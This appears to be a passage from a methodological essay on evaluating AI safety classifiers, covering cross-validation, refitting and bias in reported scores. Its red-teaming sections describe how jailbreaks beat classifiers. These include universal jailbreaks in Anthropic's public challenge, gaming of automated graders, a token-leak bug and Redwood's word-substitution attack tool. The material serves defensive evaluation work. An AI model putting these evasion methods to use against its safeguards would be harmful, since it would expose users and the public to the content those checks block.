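Linear regression provides an example that we can calculate. Suppose there are *p* independent, normally distributed features, and that both the noise and the part of the response that the features explain have a variance of 1. If there are fewer examples than features, many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly, and the usual choice is the set with the smallest total size (the sum of squares). With *n* examples, where *n* is less than *p* − 1, the average squared error on new data is

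1 + (1 − *n*/*p*) + *n*/(*p* − *n* − 1).

The first term, 1, is unavoidable noise. The second is the part of the signal that the model misses, and it shrinks as examples are added. The last term comes from fitting the noise in the training data, and it grows very fast as *n* approaches *p*. With 120 features, the average error is 3.4 for a model trained on 80 examples and 6.4 for one trained on 100. A developer who tested the first model and deployed the second would be deploying a model with nearly twice the error of the one tested, even though it was trained on 25% more data.

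Well beyond 120 examples the error falls again, to about 2.0 at 240. Statisticians call this pattern double descent, and neural networks can show it too. It is less of a threat than the example suggests, because a suitable penalty on large coefficients removes the peak here. The error at 60 examples is also only 2.5, so the developer would have seen it rising by training on two smaller portions of the data before the refit.

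More data can also improve the model but make a choice that the developer made with less data wrong. *High-Dimensional Off-Policy Evaluation Without Sample Splitting Using an Onsager Correction* (Jain, Braun and Imaizumi, 2026) proves this for reward models, which predict the payoff of an action from records of past decisions. In the paper's example, each action has about as many data points as there are features, and the payoff is an exact linear function of the features. The developer uses ten-fold cross-validation to choose between no training and a single training step of size *η* = 39/40.

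Without training, the error is 1. After one step it is approximately

(1 − *η*)² + *η*²/*α*,

where *α* is the number of training examples divided by the number of features. During cross-validation each model trains on nine-tenths of the data, so *α* is 0.9 and the error is 1.057. The developer correctly concludes that the step makes such a model worse and decides against it. With all the data, *α* is 1 and the step would have lowered the error to 0.951. The model that the developer deploys therefore has an error about 5% higher than it could have had, and collecting a larger sample with proportionally more features does not close the gap.

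The example is artificial, with numbers that fall just on either side of 1, but the effect also appeared in simulations with small neural networks. Jain and colleagues compared two ways of choosing when to stop training. The first used an inner validation split to choose, then retrained on the larger set. The second used a formula that estimates the larger model's error from that model's training data, after subtracting each example's influence on its own prediction. The models chosen with the formula had 19% to 42% less prediction error.

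The formula challenges the view that only held-out data can test a deployed model. In simulations with 2,048 features, its typical error in estimating the full-data model's performance was 0.081, compared with 0.154 for ten-fold cross-validation. But the proof requires normally distributed inputs and small networks trained in a particular way, so nobody could rely on the formula for a language model that classifies text.

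### Keeping the validation data for the models that need them

Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues (2026) offer a practical answer to the stopping problem in *TabBioMed*, which compared 23 types of model on 94 biomedical datasets. They chose each model's settings on validation data and then fitted it once more. In that final fit, they trained the types that do not stop early on the training and validation data combined. For those that do, they kept a validation split so that the stopping rule worked as before.

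With the benchmark's standard split of 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, the models that don't stop early get about a fifth more training data. The others are trained without the extra data, which avoids relying on an untried stopping rule. One dataset has samples from 50 patients before and after treatment, and Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues kept both samples from each patient on the same side of the validation split, even in the final fit.

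The order of the steps matters most here. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues refit the model before testing it, so each published score belongs to the refit model. They can do this because the test data never enter training. Withholding those data does no harm in a benchmark, since no patient depends on the resulting model. A company that leaves 15% of its known attacks out of its classifier's training data takes a risk, which it has to weigh against the risk of unknowingly deploying a badly fitted model.

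### How a medical regulator handles retraining

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, and some contain models that the manufacturer wants to retrain later. The agency handles this retraining through predetermined change control plans. It announced final guidance on these plans in December 2024, and the August 2025 version is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

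Vecchione writes in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that a plan should describe the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop, validate and implement them, and their likely impact. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new marketing application for each one. Other changes still require an application, according to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*.

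Suppose a company sells a classifier that looks for fractures in X-rays. The company's plan might allow retraining on images from additional hospitals, specify the test that each new version must pass and set the lowest acceptable recall. The company could then retrain every few months without waiting for the FDA, but it couldn't rely on the score of the version the FDA first reviewed.

Under this arrangement, the FDA approves a procedure in advance, which fits the idea that a procedure can be trusted. But the procedure must include validation of the changes, so approval doesn't replace testing. The guidance applies to medical devices and doesn't bind developers of chatbot safety classifiers. They could still use the same format by writing down, before retraining, what will change, which test the new classifier must pass and what happens if it fails.

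### How defenders of the held-out score reply

People who trust the held-out score can accept that refits vary and try to reduce the variation, for example by training several refit models and averaging their outputs. If the models differ mostly by chance, the differences largely cancel out, and the combined classifier behaves more like a typical model from that training procedure. Averaging does not remove errors that all the models share.

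Averaging several models takes more computation than running one. Ten probes still need little, but ten copies of a classifier the size of Sangfor's, which has 1.7 billion parameters, need ten times the computation for every prompt. AutoGluon's bagged ensembles average the models from cross-validation, and *refit_full* can replace such an ensemble with a single model trained on all the data. According to AutoGluon's documentation, this typically makes predictions 10 to 200 times faster but usually lowers accuracy slightly.

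A developer who can accept a slower classifier may not need a refit, and can instead deploy the cross-validation models as an ensemble. Together, these models have trained on every example, and each has been tested on examples it never trained on. Each score is for a single model, but averaging the predictions of several models usually works at least as well as using a typical one of them.

A simpler solution to the stopping problem is to fix the length of training in advance. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes for 1,000 steps and used all the training data in every step, so adding data changes neither the number of steps nor the number of passes over each example. They saw little or no overfitting on the validation sets. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) compared a fixed 300 iterations with early stopping for two neural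 networks that predict patients' survival. On the one dataset tested, early stopping slightly improved one measure for one network but generally made predictions worse. Fixing the length therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy, although a model that overfits quickly would need a carefully chosen length.

Instead of assuming that the variation between training runs is small, the developer can measure it before the refit by training many models on the original training set with different seeds and testing them all. If recall ranges from 97.8% to 98.2%, a refit with another seed will probably fall close to that range. Rare failures take many runs to rule out, since 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 20 goes badly wrong requires 59 good runs in a row. That many runs is practical for probes, and Kramár and colleagues trained 100 of each design. For a large language model, holding back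 a hundred attacks and testing the deployed model takes far less compute than training dozens of models.

Such runs also measure only the variation they reproduce. Changing the seed does not show the effect of a mislabelled batch that first enters training in the refit, or of a library updated the day before. A developer can limit both risks by checking the labels and freezing the software, but would still be relying on those checks for a model that nobody has tested on unseen attacks.

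## The view that only fresh attacks count

Many security researchers consider it too easy to test a safety classifier on attacks written before it existed, even if the developer reserved those attacks and runs the refit classifier itself on them. Attackers respond to the classifier in use, so past attacks are not a sample of future ones. On this view, a developer can learn how well the deployed classifier works only by having capable people attack it (red teaming) or by watching what real attackers do.

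### Attackers who adapt

The held-out score relies on the assumption that test data and future inputs come from the same distribution. That is reasonable for a classifier that recognises corn from radar data, since corn doesn't change its radar signature in response to the classifier. But an attacker whose prompt fails will try a different one.

Let *R*(*q*) be the deployed classifier's recall when attacks arrive in a mix *q*, and let *p* be the mix in the test set. Attackers can always go back to the old attacks, so *p* is one of the mixes open to them, and

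min over *q* of *R*(*q*) ≤ *R*(*p*).

Apart from sampling error, recall against attackers who choose the best available mix can therefore be no higher than recall on the test set. The inequality doesn't limit how much lower it can be. If recall on *p* is 98%, the worst case could be 97% or zero.

The bound applies to attackers who look for weaknesses. Many people only paste in prompts from a forum, and a refit model trained on variants of those prompts may catch more of them than the evaluated model did. Recall over a whole month's attacks could then be above the held-out score even if recall against the most capable attackers is far below it.

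An attacker who doesn't adapt can still keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of getting past the classifier, 35 attempts give a better than even chance that at least one succeeds. If recall is 99.9%, each attempt has a 0.1% chance, and it takes 693 attempts for a better than even chance. Attackers who learn from their failures should need fewer. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) report that adaptive attacks have defeated defences that did well on fixed test sets.

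### A prototype tested by people and an update tested on a data set

Anthropic used both kinds of test on its Constitutional Classifiers, but on different versions. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to read the user's input and another to read the main model's answer as it appears. The "constitution" is a list of rules about which content is forbidden and which is allowed. A language model writes training examples from these rules, and the examples are then translated, paraphrased or rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks.

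The team first built a prototype and ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject. The red-teamers had ten such questions and worked for an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), which is why the paper's summary gives the effort as over 3,000 hours. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model provides. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it useless as a product.

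The updated version differed in almost every respect:

| | Prototype | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Language model used for the classifiers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model |
| Model they guarded | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | a newer release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Forbidden subject | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | chemical weapons |
| Attacks from automated red teaming in the training data | yes | no |
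| Cost to users | about 44% of traffic refused | 0.38 percentage points more refusals than without classifiers |
| Test | about 183 active red-teamers | generated jailbreak attempts |
| Result | no universal jailbreak | success rate cut from 86% to 4.4% |

The 3,000 hours are therefore evidence about the method in general, and only indirectly about the updated version.

For the automated test, Sharma and colleagues generated jailbreak attempts on ten chemical-weapons questions. They combined published methods, methods that Anthropic's own red-teamers had found against prototypes, and various text transformations. Some of the transformations had also gone into the training data, so the team set apart 5,681 attempts that used only methods and transformations missing from that part of training, including some entirely new jailbreaks. This is similar to leaving out whole attack families.

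The paper reports the drop in the success rate as a result on held-out attempts. Anthropic's web page about the project (2025) describes a test with 10,000 generated prompts, so the 4.4% may be based on more than the 5,681 attempts. The held-out attempts may also have been used to set the two thresholds. Sharma and colleagues chose these to catch as many attacks as possible in their jailbreak data, within limits on false alarms, and they don't say that they excluded the 5,681 attempts. They had only two numbers to choose and thousands of examples, so any resulting overestimate of performance is probably small.

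The classifier that reads answers did better on the held-out attack attempts than on familiar ones. The paper suggests that the unfamiliar methods more often damaged the main model's answers, which made them look suspicious. A held-out family can be easy to catch for reasons unrelated to the classifier's ability to handle new attacks.

Sharma and colleagues also ran a sample of the bounty prompts through classifiers built with the updated methods but covering the prototype's wider range of weapons. Fewer attacks succeeded than against the prototype, and the false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. The researchers warn that these results may not be fully representative, because the red-teamers had been attacking a different system. Anyone who replays old attacks against a retrained model has the same problem, even if that model never trained on those attacks.

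### How the public challenge ended

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind Constitutional Classifiers, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The updated classifiers, which scored 4.4%, also focused on chemical weapons, but Anthropic doesn't state that these were exactly the same ones. Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the week, so everyone attacked the same ones.

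Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000. The 339 people who passed at least one question spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the challenge, in more than 300,000 chats.

If the challenge had lasted five days, Anthropic could have reported that the same classifiers had withstood every attempt. The 4.4% figure did not help predict the outcome because it is an average over thousands of separate attempts, whereas a universal jailbreak is one method that keeps working.

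The challenge was in one way easier than a real attack, because an automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough. Someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also notes that in normal operation it could have watched for users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers, and could have updated the classifiers once it learned of a weakness.

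Anthropic's later summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports the 4.4% and the one universal jailbreak together as first-generation results and doesn't mention the prototype. A reader could easily assume that all the first-generation results came from the same classifiers.

### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* is more consistent about which system each result belongs to. It compares four systems, all tested by human red-teamers. A jailbreak counts as "high-risk" here if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

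| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers, as in 2025 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads input and output together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier that passes suspicious cases to a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
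| Production system: a probe that passes suspicious cases to a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production system, and none found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions. The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which the system ran on real traffic to see what it would block. Both results are for the same design, guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper doesn't say whether Anthropic later retrained the classifiers on what the red-teamers had found. If Anthropic did, the 1,736 hours tested the earlier classifiers.

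The 87% drop reported in the summary is from the original classifiers' 2025 refusal rate of 0.38% to 0.05%. Compared with the 0.073% for the paper's own version of the 2025 design, the reduction is about a third. The two designs in the middle of the table, which are easier to compare, refused even less than the production system.

The jailbreak counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. If the production system were exactly as vulnerable as the 2025 design, it would still do at least this much better by chance about 15% of the time. If it were only as good as the two-stage system in the third row, it would have had about a 50% chance of at most one high-risk jailbreak.

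Conditions also changed between campaigns. The first system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two guarded Claude Opus 4, and the last guarded Sonnet 4.5. For the last two campaigns, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and gave red-teamers sample questions with the grading criteria. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on attack success rates that aren't comparable. Some of that criticism applies to these campaigns, although the paper reporting them does adjust for the number of queries.

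### Recognising the attack tool

An older project shows how a classifier can improve against one red team's attacks without becoming much safer. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a classifier to block any sentence that added an injury to a story (*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, 2022). Contractors then wrote injurious sentences that the classifier missed, and the researchers added these to the training data and retrained it. Some contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that lowered the classifier's score.

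On a random test set with 2,447 injurious examples, the classifier missed two before this adversarial training and two after it, a recall of 99.9% both times. But contractors with the tool needed an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the first version and 26 minutes in the last. The random test did not show this improvement or how quickly contractors could find failures in either version.

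Ziegler and colleagues also tested each classifier on the attacks collected against the others. The last version caught most attacks aimed at earlier versions, while attacks aimed at the last version worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. This is partly because the collection tool accepted only attacks that the target classifier missed, so every classifier had zero recall on its own set. Attacks collected because they beat an old classifier will therefore make almost any new one look like an improvement.

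A few months later, in Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), Ziegler was more critical of the results. The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising "telltale signs" of the attack tools' output and becoming wary of that kind of text alone. Many contractors had reused simple tactics, and the team had updated the model only once while collecting attacks with its final tools. After the paper came out, a team member wrote a blatantly injurious example in about 40 minutes. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of injury, well below even its very cautious threshold of about 0.18%.

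The post labels this explanation informed speculation, and one of the follow-up results complicates it. At a 50% threshold, the classifier let through more than 99% of the validation examples that contractors had written with the tool, so it had hardly learned to identify them with confidence. Telltale signs could still have raised its scores slightly, which might matter at a threshold of 0.18%.

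If the suspicion is right, testing on fresh attacks is not enough when they come from the same people using the same tool, because the classifier would already have been trained on attacks in that style.

### What red teaming can't measure

How much a red team finds depends on its skill and the help it gets. In the bounty for the two-stage system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, no jailbreak answered all eight questions in detail. According to a footnote, however, experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, about its work with the American and British government institutes that test AI systems, reports that giving testers direct access to classifier scores helped them find weaknesses faster.

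Nobody found a universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours of searching. If all hours were equally productive, we could be 95% confident that such jailbreaks turn up less often than once in 580 hours. But an hour of an expert's time may be as productive as a hundred of a beginner's, and the next attacker might be better than anyone in the programme. The failed search shows only that this group didn't find one with the tools and incentives it had.

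The result also depends on what counts as success. In the first bounty, most of the best reports scored well because of weaknesses in the grading. Some red-teamers reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others produced very long answers that matched more of the grading criteria. A standard that is too strict can hide real problems. Willison (2026), a software developer, noted in June that Anthropic still reported no universal jailbreak for Claude Mythos and said the jailbreak that had led the US government to act might be narrow. A programme that counts only universal jailbreaks would not record a narrow one as a failure.

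Red teaming doesn't yield a recall figure for ordinary use. The 0.005 high-risk jailbreaks per thousand queries can't be read as a miss rate of 0.0005%, because the queries include dead ends, repeated attempts and small variations on one idea. Red teaming also doesn't measure false alarms. A classifier that blocked everything would withstand any red team, and the prototype was prone to overblocking. A random sample of recent traffic is a better test of the false-positive rate, since most users with harmless questions are not trying to get past the classifier. The statistical argument for held-out data is much stronger for false positives than for recall.

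Monitoring live traffic can reveal what real attackers do, but not how many succeed unnoticed. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. Since June 2026, the system has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. On Fable 5, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% figure measures agreement between the two detectors, so it doesn't account for misuse that both miss.

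The biggest problem for a developer who retrains often is that the findings no longer count once the developer trains on them. A strict supporter of this view would have to run a new campaign after every refit. The 1,736 hours spent on the production system are roughly a year's full-time work for one person. A company that retrains as often as Sangfor couldn't repeat that for each update, so it would have to deploy some versions with no score that this view accepts.

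### What held-out families still offer

Supporters of the other two views can concede that a held-out score doesn't put an upper limit on the damage a clever attacker could do, and still defend using the score in development. Once a developer has the data, testing another model on held-out families takes only computing time. The test is also repeatable, so the developer can run two versions on identical attacks and see which attacks each one misses. With 5,681 independent attempts and a success rate of 4.4%, the standard error is 0.27 percentage points, and a red team can't get similar precision from one to five high-risk jailbreaks.

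Anthropic used such a set in its own development work. Cunningham and colleagues designed the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* using about 7,000 exchanges from past red teaming, all from people whose exchanges had never gone into classifier training. Splitting by person keeps one red-teamer's habits from appearing in both the training data and the held-out set. The team used this set to compare training objectives, the number of layers the probe reads and combinations of classifiers, then brought in human red-teamers to test the resulting system. Having people test every variant would have been impractical, as it would have been for the hundreds of probes that Google DeepMind trained for Gemini.

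The paper recommends keeping both kinds of test. It warns that relying only on synthetic benchmarks can lead to overfitting on a limited set of cases, and that bugs in the surrounding software can let attacks through even when the classifier works. The first bounty exposed one such bug, which a held-out score for the classifier alone would not have revealed. The bug let users see up to 128 more tokens (pieces of text) after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

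Fresh attacks are also becoming cheaper. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it built an automated red-teaming system, compared it with the bounties run against its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September, and met the goal on 6 October. A developer with such a system could attack each retrained model before release, which removes much of the objection about cost. But if the developer keeps training on the attacks the system finds, the classifier may learn to recognise that system's style, as Redwood suspected of its own classifier. The developer would still need attacks from other sources, and would need to test the classifier on them before training on them.

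## Optimism from fitting, model selection and repeated testing

A published score can be wrong even for the safety classifier that was evaluated. People who disagree about whether the score still applies after retraining usually assume it was right beforehand. If the published recall was four points too high before the refit, no argument about refitting can correct that error.

Statisticians call this kind of excess "optimism". Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, credits the term to a 1986 paper by Bradley Efron and uses it for the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. Fitting adapts a model partly to the noise in its training examples, which makes its score on those examples too good. In the earlier linear regression with 100 examples and 20 features, the average squared error is 1.25 on new data but 0.80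 on the training examples, so the optimism is 0.45.

Most developers know not to score a classifier on its training data. But a score on held-out data can also be too good if the developer tested many candidates and published the best result, or repeatedly used the same test set.

### The best of 20 candidates

Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a classifier on 400 attacks, and each version would catch 80% of new attacks. The standard error of each result is two percentage points, so some versions will score 78% and others 82% by chance. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the best of the 20 results will be, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the true recall. If the developer picks the best-scoring version, its measured recall will therefore average 83.7%, which is 3.7 points too high.

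The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates. It would be 2.3 points for the best of five and 5.0 for the best of 100. It shrinks much faster with a larger test set. With the invented example's 4,000 test attacks and 98% recall, the excess for the best of 20 would be only 0.4 points.

In practice the excess is often smaller than this calculation gives. Versions tested on the same attacks tend to miss the same ones, and if their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the 3.7 points fall to about 1.9. Real candidates also differ in quality. If true recall varies between versions with a standard deviation of two points, the same as the noise, the highest-scoring version will on average score 5.3 points above the typical one, with half of that lead due to higher true recall and half to optimism.

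Choosing on validation data and then testing only the winner removes the excess. Kramár and colleagues did this with their 100 seeds.

### Going back to the same test set

Baygin and colleagues list repeated use of one test set as a common cause of optimistic results. This can happen even if nobody looks at the individual test attacks, because developers can use the score alone to decide which changes to keep.

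Small decisions can add up to more optimism than one large choice. A developer might try 20 changes in turn, keeping each one that raises the test score and building the next on top of it. Suppose none of the changes affects recall on new attacks, but each moves the test score at random, with a standard deviation of half a point. Each attempt then adds 0.2 points on average, because the developer discards the changes that lower the score. If the effects add up, the final score is on average 4 points too high, compared with 0.9 points if the developer had kept only the best of the 20 changes.

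A team that improves a classifier for a year against one benchmark gets an inflated score on it, even if it never trains on the benchmark. The inflation is hard to estimate afterwards because few teams record every change they tried and dropped.

### An experiment with nothing to learn

In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) measured the effect of choosing settings on data with no pattern. They generated at least 1,000 data sets, each with 40 simulated patients split equally between two classes and 6,000 random numbers per patient in place of gene measurements. The numbers were unrelated to the classes, so any classifier would be wrong half the time on new patients.

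For each data set, Varma and Simon tried many settings of a classifier and chose the one with the lowest cross-validation error. They then trained a final classifier with that setting on all 40 patients and tested it on 20,000 new ones. For shrunken centroids, a method that compares a patient with the average of each class, the chosen setting had a mean cross-validation error of 37.8%. For support vector machines, which fit a boundary with a wide margin between the classes, it was 41.7%. The final classifiers could do no better than chance, and their error on the new patients was 50.0%. In about a fifth of the data sets, the cross-validation error was below 30%, which a researcher could easily have mistaken for a real finding.

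The final classifiers in this experiment were refit on all the data after the scoring. The scores were wrong by 12 and 8 points, but retraining did not cause these errors. Testing the refit model on a few held-back patients would have revealed the problem, as would scoring the evaluated models properly.

Varma and Simon also explain why this is hard to avoid. Suppose *k* settings are equally good, and their error estimates are independent and each as likely to be too low as too high. The chance that the lowest estimate is below the true error is then 1 − (1/2)^*k*, which is 99.9% for ten settings.

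### When tuning makes the classifier worse

Choosing settings by a noisy score can also harm the classifier itself. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tuned a classifier on 1,000 artificial data sets of 64 examples each, using four-fold cross-validation. The average cross-validation error kept falling, but the true error fell for only 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, because the later adjustments fitted only chance features of each sample.

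Tuning more settings makes overfitting the selection criterion more likely. Cawley and Talbot compared two versions of a Gaussian process classifier on 13 benchmark data sets. One version had a single setting for its sensitivity to all the features, and the other had a separate setting for each feature. The version with more settings did better on the selection criterion on all 13 data sets but had a higher test error on nine. On one data set, the error nearly doubled, from 4.4% to 8.6%.

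They also examined a shortcut that many researchers had used on these benchmarks. Each benchmark comes with up to 100 splits into training and test data. Researchers tuned on the first five splits, took the median of the chosen settings and used it for every split, instead of tuning separately for each one. For one type of classifier, this made the error look lower on 11 of the 13 data sets, by as much as 1.01 points. On several of the data sets, the reduction was larger than the typical difference between competing classifiers.

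The bias arose partly because some test examples had already been used for tuning in another split. But it persisted in an artificial experiment with no overlapping data. The median of five chosen settings is usually better than any one of them, so the shortcut gave the score of a tuning process that is impossible with a single training set. Cawley and Talbot conclude that researchers must repeat the whole selection process each time they fit a model to a new sample.

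### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation follows that rule. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* (Krstajic, Buturovic and colleagues, 2014) traces it to a 1974 paper by the statistician Mervyn Stone, who distinguished using cross-validation to choose a model from using it to assess one. With *m* candidate settings, the procedure is as follows.

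1. Divide the data into *K*ₒ outer folds and set one of them aside.
2. On the remaining data, run an inner cross-validation with *K*ᵢ folds for every setting, and choose the setting with the lowest error.
3. Train a model with that setting on all the remaining data, and test it on the outer fold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other outer folds, and average the test results.
5. For deployment, run the inner cross-validation once more on all the data, choose a setting and train a model with it on all the data.

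Steps 1 to 4 take *K*ₒ(*K*ᵢ*m* + 1) fits, according to Baygin and colleagues, and the last step takes *K*ᵢ*m* + 1 more. With five folds at each level and 20 settings, that is 505 fits for the score and 101 for the deployed model.

The developer deploys none of the outer models. Those models may use different settings, and the final run on all the data may choose a setting that none of them used. The average score is a fair estimate of how well the whole procedure performs, including the choice of settings, but the deployed model comes from a new run of that procedure and has not itself been tested.

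In Varma and Simon's experiment, nested cross-validation removed the false discoveries. For shrunken centroids on pure noise, the mean error estimate was 54.2% instead of 37.8%. Varma and Simon attribute the 4.2 points above chance to training on 39 patients instead of 40, but that can't be the cause, because more patients don't help when the data are pure noise. A more likely cause is that leaving out one patient from two equal classes puts that patient's class in the minority, which biases the classifier towards the other class. When ten of the 6,000 features did differ between the classes, nested cross-validation estimated an error of 35.3% for support vector machines, against a true error of 32.0%.

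Those data sets all had 40 patients. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* (2019) describes similar simulations over a range of sizes. On random data, both nested cross-validation and a plain split into training and test sets gave chance-level results at every size. Only methods that pooled training and test data gave overly optimistic results.

Nested cross-validation corrects only for the choices that the developer repeats inside each outer fold. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* (2009) warns against reporting the best of 124 results, and separates the optimism due to tuning a method from the optimism due to trying several. Nested cross-validation corrects for the tuning. In theory it could also correct for the choice of method, but the paper says this would take an extreme amount of computation and calls for more research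 before anyone recommends it as standard.

Computation is the main obstacle for safety classifiers too. Krstajic and colleagues found that one run of nested cross-validation can give quite different results depending on the split, so they repeated both levels 50 times with ten folds each. With 20 settings, that would take about five million fits. Most teams that fine-tune a language model could not run even the 606 fits in the smaller example, though a team training probes could. A developer with thousands of independent test attacks can instead use less computation by comparing the 20 settings on one validation set and testing the best one a single time. Baygin and colleagues likewise expect nested cross-validation to add little when the developer has fixed the model in advance and has a large untouched test set.

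### A different method with the same name

Bates and colleagues also call their method nested cross-validation, but it widens confidence intervals and doesn't choose settings. Anyone who reads "used nested cross-validation" in a report needs to find out which method the developer used.

The errors from cross-validation aren't independent, because every example is used both to train some models and to test another. The usual confidence interval treats them as if they were. In one simulation with 90 examples and 1,000 features, of which four mattered, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended 10%.

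To set the width of their confidence intervals, Bates and colleagues set aside one fold and run cross-validation on the others, which gives a predicted error. They then train a model on those other folds and test it on the fold they set aside. They square the difference between the two errors and subtract the part due to the small size of the test fold, to measure how far off the prediction was. They average this over all the folds and, in their experiments, over 200 random divisions of the data. In another simulation with the same kind of data, the resulting intervals missed the true error 13% of the time, and the usual intervals missed it 28% of the time.

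These intervals are meant to contain the error of the model trained on all the data, so they suit a refit model better than the usual interval does. This is only because they are wider. They don't remove the optimism from tuning unless the developer repeats the tuning in every fit.

In *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression*, Cao and Stringer (2026) state that nested cross-validation with *K* folds and *L* repetitions takes *LK*(*K* + 1)/2 fits. Five folds and 200 repetitions take 3,000 fits, and choosing among 20 settings by five-fold cross-validation within each fit would raise that to 303,000. For ridge regression and some related methods, they obtain the same intervals from a single fit. Their formula requires predictions that are linear in the training responses, so it doesn't apply to neural networks.

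### Bootstrap correction of the refit model's own score

All these methods hold data back from the models they test. Bootstrap correction instead takes the model trained on all the data, scores it on that same data and tries to subtract the optimism. This is very attractive for someone who wants to deploy a refit model, because the estimate is for that model and they don't have to leave any attacks out of training.

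Park and Lee (2026), in *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model*, describe the standard version, which the biostatistician Frank Harrell popularised:

1. Train the model on all *n* examples and score it on them.
2. Draw *n* examples at random from the data, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Train a new model on this resample. Score it on the resample and on the original data, and record the difference.
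4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few hundred times and average the differences.
5. Subtract the average from the score in step 1.

Suppose the refit model catches 99% of its training attacks, and the models trained on the resamples catch an average of 99.2% of the attacks in their own resamples and 97.2% of the original attacks. The estimated optimism is the difference between those two averages, 2 percentage points. Subtracting it from 99% gives a corrected recall of 97%.

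The second score in step 3 is the weak point. A resample contains on average 63.2% of the original examples, so the new model has already trained on most of the original data it is scored on. Huang (2026), in *Cross-Audit Projection for Model Risk Prediction*, gives this overlap as the reason some optimism may remain.

For a model that fits its training data perfectly, we can work out how much. Let *r* be its true recall on new attacks. It catches all the attacks in its own resample. Of the original attacks, it catches all of the 63.2% it has seen and a share *r* of the 36.8% it hasn't. The estimated optimism is therefore 0.368(1 − *r*), and the corrected recall is

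1 − 0.368(1 − *r*).

If true recall is 80%, the method estimates it at 92.6%. It removes only slightly more than a third of the optimism, and using more resamples doesn't help. This is a serious limitation for safety classifiers because large neural networks can often fit their training data almost perfectly.

Near-copies make the result even worse. In the invented example with 40 families of 500 attacks, every resample contains hundreds of attacks from every family, so the attacks it leaves out are new only in their wording, and the classifier catches about 98% of them. The corrected recall would be 99.3%, although recall on an unfamiliar family is 80%. Resampling whole families instead of single attacks would lower the estimate only to about 92.7%, because the classifier would still fit its training families perfectly.

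Scoring each new model only on the examples missing from its resample avoids the overlap, but the model being scored has trained on fewer distinct examples. The .632 estimator averages this score with the training score, giving them weights of 0.632 and 0.368. For a model that fits its training data perfectly but catches only 80% of new attacks, it would still report a recall of 87.4%. Running ordinary cross-validation inside a resample is also risky, because copies of one example can end up in both the training and test sets. *Estimating misclassification error* reports that this method's error estimates were consistently too low, sometimes by a lot.

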